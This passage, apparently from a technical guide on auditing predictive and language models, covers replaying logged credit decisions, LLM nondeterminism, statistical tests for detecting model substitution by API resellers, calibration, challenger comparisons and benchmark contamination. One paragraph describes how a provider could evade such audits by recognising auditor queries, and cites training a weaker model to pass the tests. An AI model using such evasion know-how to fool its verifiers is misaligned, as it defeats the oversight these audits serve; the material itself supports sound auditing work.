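Recalculation often takes the least work of the three. If the log includes the model's scores and the bank's policy is to approve anyone with a default probability below 12%, the auditor can apply that rule to all 40,000 scores in a spreadsheet, without querying the model. If 200 applicants with scores above 12% got loans, staff may have overridden the model, or the bank may have a second, unwritten rule. Reported figures also need to be recalculated. If the vendor's report gives an accuracy of 91% and the auditor gets 88% from the same records, the vendor may have left out some loans, perhaps those that borrowers repaid early. The auditor then has to judge whether leaving them out was justified.

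How closely a rebuilt model should match the original depends on the type of model. If the vendor's product is a scorecard that adds up published points for income, debts and years in the job, the auditor can program it in an afternoon and should get identical scores. A machine-learning model is harder to rebuild because training usually involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the data, so two correct copies can disagree on some applicants. The auditor can train several copies with different random starts and check whether the vendor's model differs from them more than they differ from each other. The auditor in the lender example has no training data, so they can rebuild the model only if it is a scorecard and the vendor hands over the points.

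### Testing the log claim

To test the claim about the log, the auditor replays the decisions recorded in it. The auditor first asks the vendor to make the version named in the bank's approval record available through the auditor's interface and to leave it unchanged until the test is over. If the bank approved more than one version during the period the log covers, the auditor needs all of them and the date each went live. *Time to audit your AI algorithms* (Sandu, Wiersma and Manichand, 2022) points out that checking algorithms that keep learning requires the owner to store every change and the historical training data. If the vendor has deleted an old version, nobody can replay the decisions it made.

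The auditor then draws 299 logged decisions at random. If all of them match, the sample is large enough to rule out a mismatch rate of 1%.

Next, the auditor has to rebuild the inputs as they stood on the day of each decision. This can be the slowest part of the work. The log may contain the date an applicant started a job, while the model needs the number of months in the job. If the bank's software calculates that number from the current date, an application from March will gain eight months of employment when the auditor replays it in November, so the auditor has to set the software's date back to the date of the decision. Credit records also change, because lenders report new balances and credit bureaus correct old ones, so the auditor needs the bureau's report as the bank received it.

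To set the tolerance, the auditor can send 20 applications to the frozen version five times each and see how much the scores vary. If they agree to the fourth decimal place, which is as far as the log goes, a tolerance of 0.0001 allows for rounding and little else. The auditor should also check that the test can detect a different version, which can be done by sending the same 20 applications to the previous version if the vendor still has it. If its scores also fall within 0.0001 of the approved version's, either the two versions are nearly identical or their differences show up only on other applications. Either way, matching scores on these 20 would be weak evidence of which version made the decisions.

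Scores close to the approval threshold need a separate rule. A logged score of 0.1200 might have been rounded from 0.11996, an approval, or 0.12004, a refusal, and the two differ by less than the tolerance. Since the vendor's claim is about decisions, the stricter rule is to count every reversed decision as a mismatch and then find out why it happened.

Suppose that 291 of the 299 decisions match and eight do not. The auditor looks for the cause by changing one thing at a time:

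- **Data.** The auditor compares the rebuilt inputs with the archived records. In five cases the credit bureau had corrected a balance after the decision, and the auditor had used the corrected figure. With the original figure, all five match.
- **Version.** The auditor runs the remaining three on the previous version. Two of them, both dated 3 June, now match exactly. The bank had approved the new version on 1 June, so it was still using the old one two days later.
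- **Code.** The last case gives an approval on both versions, but the log has a refusal. The bank's own software turns out to refuse anyone who leaves the address field blank, whatever the model's answer.

The first five mismatches were the auditor's fault and do not count against the vendor. A corrected balance could also have produced a match by accident, so the auditor has to rebuild all 299 inputs from the original bureau reports and replay them, not just the cases that failed.

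If the other three mismatches remain, the log claim is false as the vendor stated it. With three mismatches in 299 decisions, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the mismatch rate in the whole log is below about 2.6%, or roughly 1,030 decisions. Knowing the causes, the auditor can get a more precise answer by replaying every decision from the first days of June and every application with a blank address. The vendor might then make a narrower claim that excludes those decisions, and the auditor would have to test that claim on a fresh sample.

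### Why a language model may not repeat itself

Conventional credit models usually give the same score for the same input, apart from the last few decimal places, but language models often give different answers to the same question. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally choosing each at random from a list of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, which should make its answers repeatable, but in practice they often still vary.

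Part of the reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that batching is the main reason the order of addition changes between two identical requests. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. The answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise explains that the calculation can be fully determined for a given batch, but users have no control over which batch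 their request lands in. A common explanation is that graphics chips do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. This is mostly wrong for language models, according to the Thinking Machines Lab paper, because the same multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide between them, and everything after that point may differ. *Stochastic CHAOS*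 (2026) cites studies in which the model's accuracy on its task also varied between repeated runs at temperature zero.

Engineers can remove this variation. When the Thinking Machines team replaced the calculations that depend on batch size with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. The replacements were slower. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another approach, LLM-42, which generates text in the usual way, then checks it and redoes any part that fails. An operator can use LLM-42 only for the requests that need it, which avoids slowing down the rest.

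*CoRun* (2026) reports a test of another method on three models. Its developers ran 32 prompts on each model, first one at a time and then in a batch of 32, and got exactly the same tokens and probabilities both ways. However, they generated at most eight tokens per prompt, and the Feynman answers did not diverge until the 103rd token. The identical probabilities are better evidence than the identical text, because a rounding difference would change the probabilities long before it changed a word.

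An auditor should ask whether a reproducible mode was on when the model made the logged decisions. Turning it on only for the audit makes the new answers repeatable but does not reproduce the original ones, which depended on whatever else the server was processing at the time.

### Setting a tolerance for answers that vary

With a trusted copy of the language model, an auditor can still replay individual answers closely. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works even when the model chooses tokens at random. The provider and the auditor share the seed, the number used to generate the random choices. The auditor feeds the provider's finished answer into the trusted copy, which calculates the token it would have chosen at each position with that seed. If the tokens differ, the auditor measures how much higher the copy scored its own token than the provider's.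 A small gap suggests rounding, while a large one suggests that something else changed.

In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Honest runs on trusted machines set the tolerance, and the auditor flags a provider only if its average gap is larger than those runs produce. The researchers also tested the method on models with 4-bit quantization, which cuts costs by storing each weight less precisely. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish the quantized models from honest runs almost perfectly.

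A tolerance that allows for more kinds of honest variation also hides more faults. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted runs on two different types of graphics chip, one of their models varied enough that they had trouble detecting a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. They detected it much better when the chips matched. The auditor therefore has to decide which machines and settings the claim covers before measuring normal variation.

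The method requires the model's weights, so it suits models that anyone can download. An auditor who can only query the model has to compare distributions, meaning how often each answer occurs over many runs. Suppose the bank also has a language model that reads applicants' explanations of missed payments and labels each problem "temporary" or "ongoing". The auditor draws 299 logged explanations and sends each one to the model 20 times. On average, two runs on the same explanation disagree 3% of the time.

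If the same model produced the log under the same conditions, comparing each logged label with one fresh run should give about nine mismatches. Fifteen or more would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so the auditor might set the limit at 14. Without the repeated runs, nine mismatches would have looked like errors in the log.

This works for the log as a whole, but not for individual applicants. The model really did produce all eight answers that put Feynman's birth in "New York City". If the log contains a label that the model gives in one run out of a hundred, a replay cannot show whether the model produced that label or someone changed the record later. The auditor should also report how many applicants get a different label from one run to the next. These applicants' outcomes may depend on how busy the server was, which the bank probably does not want even if the log is accurate.

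### Checking which model answered

To check whether the model behind the audit interface is the one that serves the bank's customers, an auditor can start with the version records, which should show who approved each version, when it went live and when the bank replaced it. The vendor can also provide a hash, a short string that a program calculates from the model's file. In practice, changing a single weight changes the hash, so two files with the same hash are the same file. But the vendor could send the hash of the approved file while running a different one, so the hash helps only if someone the auditor trusts calculates it from the file in use.

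The auditor in the lender example can also check the model against the bank's decisions about real customers. If the auditor draws 299 decisions from the past week and the frozen version reproduces them all, the model behind the audit interface very probably agrees with the live model on at least 99% of recent applications. The vendor could not have treated those applicants differently, because nobody knew then which of them the auditor would draw.

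For language models, where the same model may answer differently each time, researchers have developed statistical tests. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out the first widely cited one:

1. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted reference copy and to the service under audit, and collects several answers to each prompt from both.
2. The auditor compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and counts how often they have the same token in the same place.
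3. If the two models are the same, an answer from the service should resemble the reference answers as much as they resemble each other. The test statistic measures how far this is from being true.
4. To see how large the statistic could be by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two piles many times and recalculates it. If the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

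With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as quantization and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text). Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The same test can compare a service with its own earlier answers, which is useful when no independent copy of the model exists.

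The test's weakness is that honest differences also set it off. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ran five models with six combinations of instructions, temperature and supporting documents, as a company might when building a product on top of a model. The 2024 test raised an alarm in 29 of the 30 trials in which the service was running the right model. It also caught all 60 substitutions, but that means little for a test that almost always raises an alarm. These trials are a little unfair to the 2024 test, because it checks whether two services give the same distribution of answers, and new instructions do change the distribution. An auditor checking that customers get exactly the configuration the bank approved would want to know about such changes, but an auditor who suspects that a reseller has swapped in a cheaper model would consider these alarms false.

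Fang and colleagues designed their method, KBF, for the second situation. It asks for obscure numerical facts at the edge of what the reference model knows, where the model keeps giving the same answer but other models often give a different one. The answer can be wrong as long as the model repeats it. The auditor first measures how often the reference model contradicts its own earlier answers, takes a cautious upper estimate of that rate, and raises an alarm if the service under audit disagrees with those answers significantly more often. In the developers' own tests across 16 commercial models, KBF caught all 155 substitutions by a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the right model. It also made no errors in the trials with changed instructions and settings.

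Fang and colleagues then audited 28 services on six platforms that resell access to other companies' models, and flagged seven. On one platform, answers from a service sold as Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the reference answers 47.9% of the time, while the real model's answers differed from its own earlier ones 4.3% of the time. They treat a flag as a reason to investigate, because the test does not show why the answers differ.

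A reseller can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a method that looks for this by asking a service for random numbers or strings of digits. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits. When a substitute handled 30% of requests, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases with no substitution. The detection rate covers only pairs of models that an earlier trial had shown could be told apart.

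IRIS also found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model. Zhang and colleagues attribute these to quantization and differences in low-level software. Two providers may therefore give measurably different answers under the same model name without any dishonest intent. When Fang and colleagues tested IRIS with changed instructions and settings, it raised six false alarms in 30 trials and missed 12 of 60 substitutions. In simulations of partial substitution, their own method reached a 95% detection rate only once a budget substitute handled 15% to 34% of requests, or a substitute of the same class as the original handled 22% to 55%, depending on the models.

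*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, uses the pattern of unusual answers to distinguish honest changes, such as a new temperature or instruction, from partial substitution, where some requests go to a different model. An honest change tends to make the whole batch of answers somewhat more or less typical of the claimed model. Partial substitution leaves most answers normal but makes a few very unlikely for that model, and an auditor who looks only at the average could miss them.

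All these tests can fail if the provider recognises the auditor's questions and sends them to the real model. For this reason, Fang and colleagues generate new, ordinary-looking questions, but they do not claim that the method is secure against a provider who can identify every one. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass such tests. A provider can give stronger evidence against substitution with a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, but this is still impractical for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about half an hour for each pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and a model needs roughly one pass for every token it writes.

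### Two audits that repeated someone's work

In summer 2020, researchers at Northeastern University audited pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by having them play 12 computer games. Employers give pymetrics data on how their best current employees play, and the company trains a model to find applicants who play similarly. Pymetrics claimed that every model it released passed the four-fifths rule, a guideline in US employment practice. Under this rule, the lowest pass rate of any group must be at least 80% of the highest. If 60% of men and 45% of women pass, the ratio is 0.75 and the model fails.

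The auditors had far more access than the auditor in the lender example. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, reports that the company gave them its source code, documentation and representative datasets. They read the code to check that it calculated the ratio correctly for seven groups defined by race, ethnicity or gender. They then ran the company's training process on datasets they had designed to produce a biased model that would still pass the check. Every attempt failed. The software either trained an unbiased model or could not find a model that met the rule.

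The auditors also examined how pymetrics handled applicants' incomplete results before they reached the model. The company filled each gap with the median value for that measurement (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, 2021). This affected some demographic groups more than others, but the auditors found that it made no substantial difference to the fairness test, so the test alone would not have revealed the unequal effect.

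Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, but their conclusion covers only what the company claimed about its testing process. They did not examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job. A model that chose applicants almost at random could pass the four-fifths rule, and repeating the company's test exactly would confirm that it passed.

Pymetrics paid for the audit, which raises a question about the auditors' independence. To limit the company's influence, the auditors took the whole payment in advance as a grant to the university, did not tell the company which methods they would use, and kept the right to publish whatever they found. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the 2021 paper, but according to a note in it, the company did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

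The second audit repeated the work of human reviewers. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit of the department published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

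Rounding and random choice cannot explain a gap of that size, because both sets of reviewers checked the same companies against the same law. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's explanation was that the department had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt write that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. The comparison is therefore evidence about how thoroughly the department checked, but only indirect evidence about the hiring tools, since the reviews examined what companies had published about them.

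The figures also do not measure the rate of non-compliance. Seventeen is a count of potential violations, and one company may have several. The 32 companies were not a random sample, because the department took them from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public audit under the law as of early November 2024 and found 44 reports, which covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Neither review covered employers that published nothing.

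The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including stronger reviews of bias audits and more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found, so it may never be clear how many of the 17 were real.

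## Comparing outputs with a benchmark

An auditor cannot tell from a replay whether a model's answers are good, and needs to compare them with something outside the model. This can be later real-world outcomes, the output of a challenger model (a second model built for the same task), or a reference dataset (a set of cases with agreed correct answers).

| Benchmark | What the auditor compares | Usual measures | Main weakness |
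|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Predictions with what happened | Error rates, ranking accuracy, calibration | Outcomes take time, and refused applicants have none |
| Challenger model | Two models' predictions on the same cases | Difference in accuracy, rate of disagreement | Both models can be wrong together |
| Reference dataset | Outputs with agreed answers | Error rate for each type of case | The model may have seen the answers, or the cases may not resemble its real work |

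### Deciding what to expect

The proposed revision of ISA 520, on analytical procedures, gives financial auditors a way to decide what would count as a problem before they see the results. As the AUASB summarises the draft, an auditor who compares figures in order to find misstatements must do three things:

1. Form an expectation that is precise enough to detect a misstatement, using reliable information and a relationship that is plausible and predictable.
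2. Set a threshold for the differences that need no further investigation. It cannot exceed performance materiality, a limit that auditors set below the amount that would matter for the accounts as a whole, in case several small errors add up.
3. Investigate any larger difference to find out whether there is a misstatement.

A credit model supplies its own expectation. Suppose the auditor in the lender example has 2,000 loans that are old enough for the bank to know who defaulted, and the model gave these borrowers an average default probability of 7%. About 140 of them should have defaulted. If the loans are independent of each other, chance would typically move the count by about 11 in either direction, so the auditor decides in advance to investigate a difference of more than 25. (The margin should be wider if many borrowers work for the same employer, since one factory closure could cause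 dozens of defaults.)

With only 200 loans, the auditor would expect 14 defaults, give or take about four. That expectation is too imprecise for the auditor to tell a sound model from one that understated the risk by a fifth.

A matching total is still weak evidence by itself. A model that gave every borrower a 7% chance of default would also predict 140 defaults, but it would be useless for choosing between applicants. The draft of ISA 330 has a similar rule for company accounts. If an auditor responds to a significant risk only with procedures that look for errors in the figures, those procedures must include tests of individual items as well as analytical comparisons.

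### What later happened to the borrowers

Outcomes analysis, one of the two main components of validation in SR 26-2, starts with defining the outcome. "Default" might mean 90 days late within a year of the loan, or any missed payment. The auditor should use the same definition as the model's developers, or the comparison will measure the difference between the definitions.

Even a simple-sounding outcome can be hard to establish. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons use to predict whether inmates will reoffend. A return to prison does not always mean a new offence, because some people go back for a crime they committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a program that labelled each release. Specialists checked random samples of the labels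 and explained the mistakes, and the researchers revised the program until its labels matched the specialists'.

They also had to wait five years to know who had not reoffended. People who reoffend quickly show up in the data long before anyone can be sure about the rest. Loan data has the same problem. If "default" means within a year, a three-month-old loan can already count as a default but not yet as repaid, so the auditor should use only loans that are at least a year old.

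**Error rates.** Overall accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is easy to calculate and often misleading. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit models, leaves it out. In its data 21.8% of borrowers defaulted, so a model that always predicted "no default" would be 78% accurate. RisCanvi was 71.5% accurate for people released in 2019 but missed 84% of those who reoffended. Because 29% of the people released reoffended, predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been about 71% accurate.

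A simpler scoring system that Singh and Castillo built was only about 65% accurate, but it missed just 17% of the people who reoffended. It wrongly flagged 43% of those who did not reoffend, compared with 5% for RisCanvi. An auditor should therefore report the two kinds of error separately, since they matter differently to a bank and its applicants.

**Ranking accuracy.** The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* puts a margin of error on each AUC with a standard approximation. For an AUC of A, with d defaulters and r borrowers who repaid, the variance is

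[A(1 − A) + (d − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (r − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (d × r)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Suppose 170 of the 2,000 borrowers defaulted and the vendor's model has an AUC of 0.66. The formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.61 to 0.71. This is wide for a sample of 2,000 because there are so few defaulters.

Another common measure in credit is KS, the largest gap at any cutoff between the share of defaulters and the share of good borrowers whose risk scores are above it. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) reports KS values from 41.31% to 43.63% for 100 credit-card models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. One model may therefore beat another by a single point of KS purely by chance.

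**Calibration.** A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities roughly match how often the event happens (Cavus, 2026, *Mitigating the Multiplicity Burden*). For example, about 10% of the loans it gives a 10% probability of default should default. A model can rank borrowers perfectly and still be badly calibrated, since halving every probability leaves the ranking unchanged. To check calibration, the auditor groups the loans by predicted probability and compares expected with actual defaults in each group.

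| Predicted chance of default | Loans | Defaults expected | Defaults observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | 500 | 14 | 15 |
| 4% to 8% | 600 | 36 | 39 |
| 8% to 12% | 900 | 90 | 116 |
| All | 2,000 | 140 | 170 |

The total is 30 above the expectation, more than the threshold of 25, and nearly all of the excess is among the riskiest borrowers. Their default rate was 12.9%, above the bank's 12% cutoff. Before blaming the model, the auditor should check whether the bank and the vendor define default in the same way, and whether the local economy got worse after the bank made the loans.

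### Testing the prediction claim with a challenger

The vendor claims that its model predicts default better than a simple alternative. As the alternative, the auditor fits a logistic regression with five inputs to older loans from the bank's records. A logistic regression is a formula that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability.

Logistic regression can be a strong benchmark. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), an ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.8902. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.8940, and the best model in the study reached 0.8996.

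The auditor settles the rest of the test design before running the test. A model is right about a loan if it puts the borrower on the correct side of the bank's 12% cutoff, and the vendor's model has to lead by at least one percentage point for the difference to matter. The 2,000 test loans must be new to both models, so they should date from after the vendor finished training.

| | Challenger right | Challenger wrong |
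|---|---|---|
| **Vendor's model right** | 1,740 | 90 |
| **Vendor's model wrong** | 60 | 110 |

The vendor's model is right about 91.5% of the loans and the challenger about 90.0%. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor can use McNemar's test. It ignores the 1,850 loans on which the models were both right or both wrong, because these say nothing about which model is better. If the two were equally accurate, each of the other 150 loans would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the split should be close to 75 each. The statistic measures how far the split is from even:

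(90 − 60)² / (90 + 60) = 900 / 150 = 6.0

If the two models were equally accurate, a value of 6.0 or more would occur about 1.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.014), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The test is more sensitive because it compares the models loan by loan. If the auditor treated 91.5% and 90.0% as results from two separate samples, p would be about 0.10, and the result would be inconclusive.

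The auditor needs to keep both models' outputs for every loan. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* had to treat the two AUCs as independent because the paired scores from the original experiment were not saved. That assumption makes a real difference between the models harder to detect.

A small p-value does not show that the lead is large enough to matter. The 95% interval for the vendor's lead runs from about 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points. The auditor can conclude that the vendor's model was more accurate on these loans, but not that it led by at least the one point fixed in advance. Narrowing the margin of error from 1.2 points to half a point would take about 11,500 loans.

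### Applicants who have no outcome

All 2,000 borrowers in the test got a loan, so the bank does not know how the applicants it refused would have repaid. A larger dataset of loans would not help. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online lending platform, but those records also cover only people who received a loan.

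The gap affects the comparison because, if the bank followed the vendor's model, the model put all 2,000 borrowers below the 12% cutoff. Its accuracy of 91.5% is then just the share who repaid, and a rule that approved everybody would have scored the same on these loans.

In that case, all 150 disagreements are borrowers the challenger would have refused, and 60 of them (40%) defaulted. A 12% cutoff makes sense only if one default costs the bank about as much as seven good loans earn. At that ratio, the bank would have gained by refusing all 150, even though the challenger was wrong about the 90 who repaid.

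This result does not show that the challenger is the better model, because the comparison covers only approved loans. The vendor's model had already screened out the applicants it rated worst, and the comparison does not measure how well it did so. Its AUC is therefore probably lower on approved loans than it would be on all applicants.

The auditor can at least work out how much the comparison depends on the missing outcomes. Suppose the bank refused 1,000 applicants over the same period, and the challenger would have approved 200 of them. The other 800 do not affect the comparison, because both models would have refused them. The vendor's model would be more accurate over all 3,000 applicants only if more than 85 of the 200 would have defaulted.

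There are several ways to fill the gap, none of them complete:

- The bank can approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see what happens. This gives the best evidence, but the bank has to accept the losses.
- A credit bureau may know how some refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, although the terms may have been different.
- The auditor can run both models on older loans, from a time when the bank approved applicants more freely.
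- Statisticians can estimate the missing outcomes from approved borrowers who look similar, a method called reject inference. It assumes that people with the same recorded details would repay alike, which is doubtful if staff refused some of them for reasons that nobody recorded.

Without such evidence, the auditor can conclude only that the vendor's model was more accurate than this challenger on approved loans at the bank's cutoff. The auditor still doesn't know whether the vendor's model predicts default better among all applicants.

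### Why two good models disagree

The vendor's model and the challenger model gave different results for 150 of 2,000 loans, or 7.5%. The loans' outcomes show that the vendor's model was right in 90 of those 150 cases. Without the outcomes, an auditor might have counted all 150 as errors by the vendor's model.

Equally accurate models can be wrong about different people, which *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) calls predictive multiplicity. In the paper's example, four models are each wrong about 25 of 100 cases. Any two of them disagree about 50 cases, and in every case at least one model differs from the others. When only two answers are possible, two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. In the lender example, error rates of 8.5% and 10% allow any disagreement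 rate from 1.5% (their difference) to 18.5% (their sum).

Measured rates of disagreement between similar models vary widely. In a well-known dataset of criminal defendants, Marx and colleagues found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for over 17% of people. Singh and Castillo found less disagreement among 78 similar models for the Catalan prisons, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained groups of 50 medical-image models that were identical except for some of their random starting weights. All but two were statistically indistinguishable from the best model in their group, yet they often disagreed about individual patients.

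| Study | Prediction | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | Reoffending, US | People whose prediction depends on which near-best model is used | 44% |
| Singh and Castillo | Reoffending, Catalonia | Chance that two random models disagree about a random person | 9% |
| Singh and Castillo | Reoffending, Catalonia | People about whom at least one of the 78 models disagrees | About 30% |
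| Lockfisch and colleagues | Diagnosis from medical images | Cases on which a group of 50 models is not unanimous | 1.2% to 50%, depending on the task and type of model |

These figures measure different things. Adding models to a group can raise the share of cases on which they do not all agree, but cannot lower it. An auditor who reports a disagreement rate should say how many models it covers and how close they are in accuracy.

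Disagreements tend to occur near the cutoff. Singh and Castillo found this in the prison data, and *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) found it in clinical predictions. In the clinical predictions, disagreement also fell as the models had more data to learn from. Using nine credit datasets, Cavus found that disagreement affects the rarer class more, which in lending is usually the defaulters. Adjusting the models' probabilities to improve calibration was associated with less disagreement.

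The auditor can use the gap between the two models' probabilities to decide which disagreements to investigate. If the vendor's model gives an applicant an 11.5% chance of default and the challenger gives 12.5%, the estimates are close, even though they fall on opposite sides of the approval cutoff. If the probabilities are 3% and 35%, the auditor should examine the applicant's file, because one of the models may have received a wrong input or may not account for something important.

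Models can also agree and be wrong, as both were about 110 of the loans. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, propose sending cases to a human expert when a group of models gives unstable answers, but point out that models can all agree on a wrong answer. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all the models in a group misdiagnosed. An auditor who checked only disagreements would miss such cases.

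The choice between two equally good models can decide whether an applicant gets a loan. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that some predictions vary so much between trained models that the decisions are effectively arbitrary. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) describes this variation as inherent in machine learning, not a failure by the provider.

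They argue, though, that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons, and that providers should tell users how much the outputs of comparable models differ in each case. The Act also mentions groups of persons, so a provider might reply that accuracy figures for different kinds of applicant are enough.

### Reference datasets with agreed answers

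Some outputs have no later outcome to compare them with. The bank's language model labels applicants' explanations of missed payments "temporary" or "ongoing", and nothing that happens afterwards will settle whether a label was right. The auditor needs a set of explanations with labels that competent people agree on:

1. The auditor writes down what each label means, including what to do with doubtful cases.
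2. The auditor draws 500 explanations at random from the log, so that the test resembles the model's real work.
3. Two credit officers label them independently, without seeing the model's answers.
4. A third officer decides the cases on which they differ.
5. The auditor runs the model on all 500 and counts each type of error separately.

The disagreements between the two officers are also useful. Suppose they agree on 90% of the explanations, and each labels 80% "temporary". Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Many of the 10% on which the officers disagree may have no clear answer. If one model then scores 91% and another 93%, the difference may show only which model more often matches the third officer's judgment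 in those cases.

The 80% is also a baseline for the auditor. A program that labelled everything "temporary" would be right 80% of the time, so a model that scores 85% is only five percentage points better. The result would be worse still if the model missed most of the "ongoing" cases, which are the ones the bank most needs to find.

### Extra problems with language models

Developers of language models often report scores on public benchmarks, which are reference datasets that anyone can download. These scores are harder to interpret than the results of a private test.

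Language models learn from large collections of text, which may include the benchmark's questions and answers. This problem is called contamination, and it means a model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. To check for it, an auditor can write new questions of the same kind. Suppose the model gets 88% of 500 public questions right but only 79% of 500 new ones. The nine-point gap has a margin of error of less than five points, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the new questions might be harder, so the auditor should also have people answer a sample from each set to compare their difficulty. Contamination can also affect a credit model if the vendor trained it on the loans in the test.

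A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. A 90% score on multiple-choice questions about lending law doesn't show that a model writes lawful refusal letters, though a vendor might claim it does. Choosing the right answer from four options is a different task from explaining to an applicant why the bank refused a loan.

The auditor can list what the real task requires and check that the test covers each item. The auditor can also check how well a crude shortcut scores on the test. If a program that labels any explanation containing the word "hospital" as "temporary" scores nearly as well as the language model, the test cannot show that the model understands the explanations.

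**Error bars.** A score depends on which questions the test happens to include. If 90% of 400 letters are acceptable, the margin of error is about three points. With language models, variation between runs adds to this margin. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), several models scored the same 572 CVs seven times. Up to 18% of the shortlist changed with GPT-6.1 Sol and up to 30% with GPT-6 Luna, partly because many applicants were tied at the cutoff. Another model in the study gave almost the same scores every time.

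Running each case several times reduces the effect of variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from having so few cases. An auditor who treats five runs of 400 letters as 2,000 separate letters will report a margin of error that is too narrow.

An operator's instructions can also affect a model's results. *CreditAudit* (2026), which is not about lending despite its name, tested language models with instructions that had the same meaning but different wording. The average score across all the models hardly changed, but some models' scores moved much more than others'. The auditor should therefore test the bank's model with the instructions the bank uses.

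**Automated graders.** Reading thousands of letters takes a long time, so testers often have a second language model grade them. The grader's mistakes then become part of the result. The auditor can measure them by having people grade a random sample of the same letters. Suppose the grader passes 98% of the letters that people consider good, and also 40% of the bad ones. If it passes 86% of all the letters, the true share of good ones, g, satisfies

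0.98g + 0.40(1 − g) = 0.86

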